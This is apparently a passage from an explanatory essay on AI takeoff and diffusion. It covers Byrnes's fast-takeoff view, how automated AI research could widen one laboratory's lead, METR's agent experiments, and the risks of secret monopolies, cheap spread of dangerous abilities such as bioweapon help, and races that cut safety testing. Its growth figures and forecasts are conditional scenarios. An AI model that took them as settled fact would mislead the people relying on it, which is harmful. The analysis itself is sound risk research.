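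If he is right, the formula does not apply. He expects the new system to need so little compute that tens of thousands of groups could train one. The leader would win by finishing before anyone else noticed. In 2025 and 2026, even published designs took four to ten months to reach another developer's large model, and a transition lasting weeks would be over before then.

Neither side can settle this from the record, since every case in it involves language models. One reader replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that the usual arguments for gradual progress also apply to other kinds of AI, and that Byrnes had not answered them convincingly. Engineers also needed months of training runs to make even the successful architectures work in large models, which is another reason to doubt his view. Byrnes would answer that this comes from language models' dependence on data and compute, which the system he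 describes would not share. Nobody can test that until someone builds such a system.

### What automated research would change

If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, the leader could use its best model to make discoveries in private, and each discovery would help it find the next. Suppose everyone's compute grows fivefold a year and rivals' software improves threefold. If automation doubles the leader's speed, its software improves ninefold (3²) in a year, putting it three times ahead. That lead equals about five months of rivals' combined progress in compute and software. If automation makes the leader five times as fast, it is 81 times ahead after a year, a lead of more than 19 months.

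Leaks would limit the lead. If every discovery reached rivals after six months, they would have the software the leader had six months before. In the faster case, that software would be about 16 times less efficient than the leader's, but the gap would stop growing.

Both examples assume that software can improve this fast without more compute. Ho explains that models of automated research depend on the returns to research, r. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, and progress can accelerate by itself when r is greater than 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. They may also be too high, because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from running a few old ideas on bigger computers. Ho leans towards thinking that limited compute would hold back automated research, but gives about a 15 per cent chance that software could improve by five orders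 of magnitude in a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

There are few direct measurements. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, studied attempts to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on runs by AI agents and estimated that agents were more cost-effective than human labour only for budgets below a threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000. These results are preliminary and cover one small task and the agents available by July 2026, so they are weak evidence of what a laboratory's newest internal model can do.

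Automation would also speed up copying. Agents could read a new paper, write the software and test hundreds of settings. ByteDance's researchers needed about two months to make up for settings that DeepSeek had left out of the R1 paper, and agents should be good at that kind of search. But agents could not shorten the final training run as much. Training a large model can occupy a cluster for two months, so even if copying were perfectly automated, a new architecture would probably take a few months to appear in a rival's frontier model.

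If AI agents automate research, leads could get longer or shorter, depending largely on whether the leader sells its best agent. Rivals who can buy the agent get much of the same speed and can also train on its answers. If the leader keeps the agent for its own use, rivals have nothing to copy and may not know how far behind they are. Automated research would give a laboratory a stronger reason to withhold its best model than any it has had so far.

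### The risks of slow and fast diffusion

Suppose one laboratory finds a design worth 100 times its compute. If it keeps the design secret and its rivals' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, they would take 20 months to catch up. Until then, the laboratory's managers, or a government with power over them, would control abilities that no one else could match or defend against. Secrecy would also rule out public evaluations and widespread research on making the system safe, as Byrnes notes.

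How much power this lead would give a laboratory depends on the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that a gap in compute matters less and less when performance has an upper limit. On the MIT study's estimate for one exam, a tenfold gain raises a score of 50 per cent to 69, but a score of 95 per cent only to 98. If passing the exam is enough, followers soon have an AI that can do it. The gap persists when performance has no upper limit, as with the length of programming project a model can complete. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that abilities with an upper limit will spread widely, while those without one will stay with a few rich developers, so the two kinds call for opposite policies.

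If the design spreads within weeks, no one has a monopoly, but any dangerous ability spreads with it. Ho gives the example of a model that could help novices make biological weapons. When efficiency improves quickly, many more people can soon afford to train such a model, and a government that can supervise five companies may be unable to supervise hundreds.

Fast diffusion also pressures developers to hurry. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a lead of one or two years could slow down to make a powerful system safe, but that with a lead of one or two months it would be in a race with no time for caution. Byrnes calls slowing down in this way "burning" the lead. He thinks it would require excellent secrecy and a large lead, and would gain months at most.

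A long lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and competition discourages that. Aschenbrenner observes that a single company may be unwilling to adopt security measures that slow its research by even 10 per cent, although all companies would be better off if everyone adopted them. In 2025 and 2026, rivals typically matched the best model in about 56 days, so a laboratory that spent three more months testing before each release would usually have lost first place.
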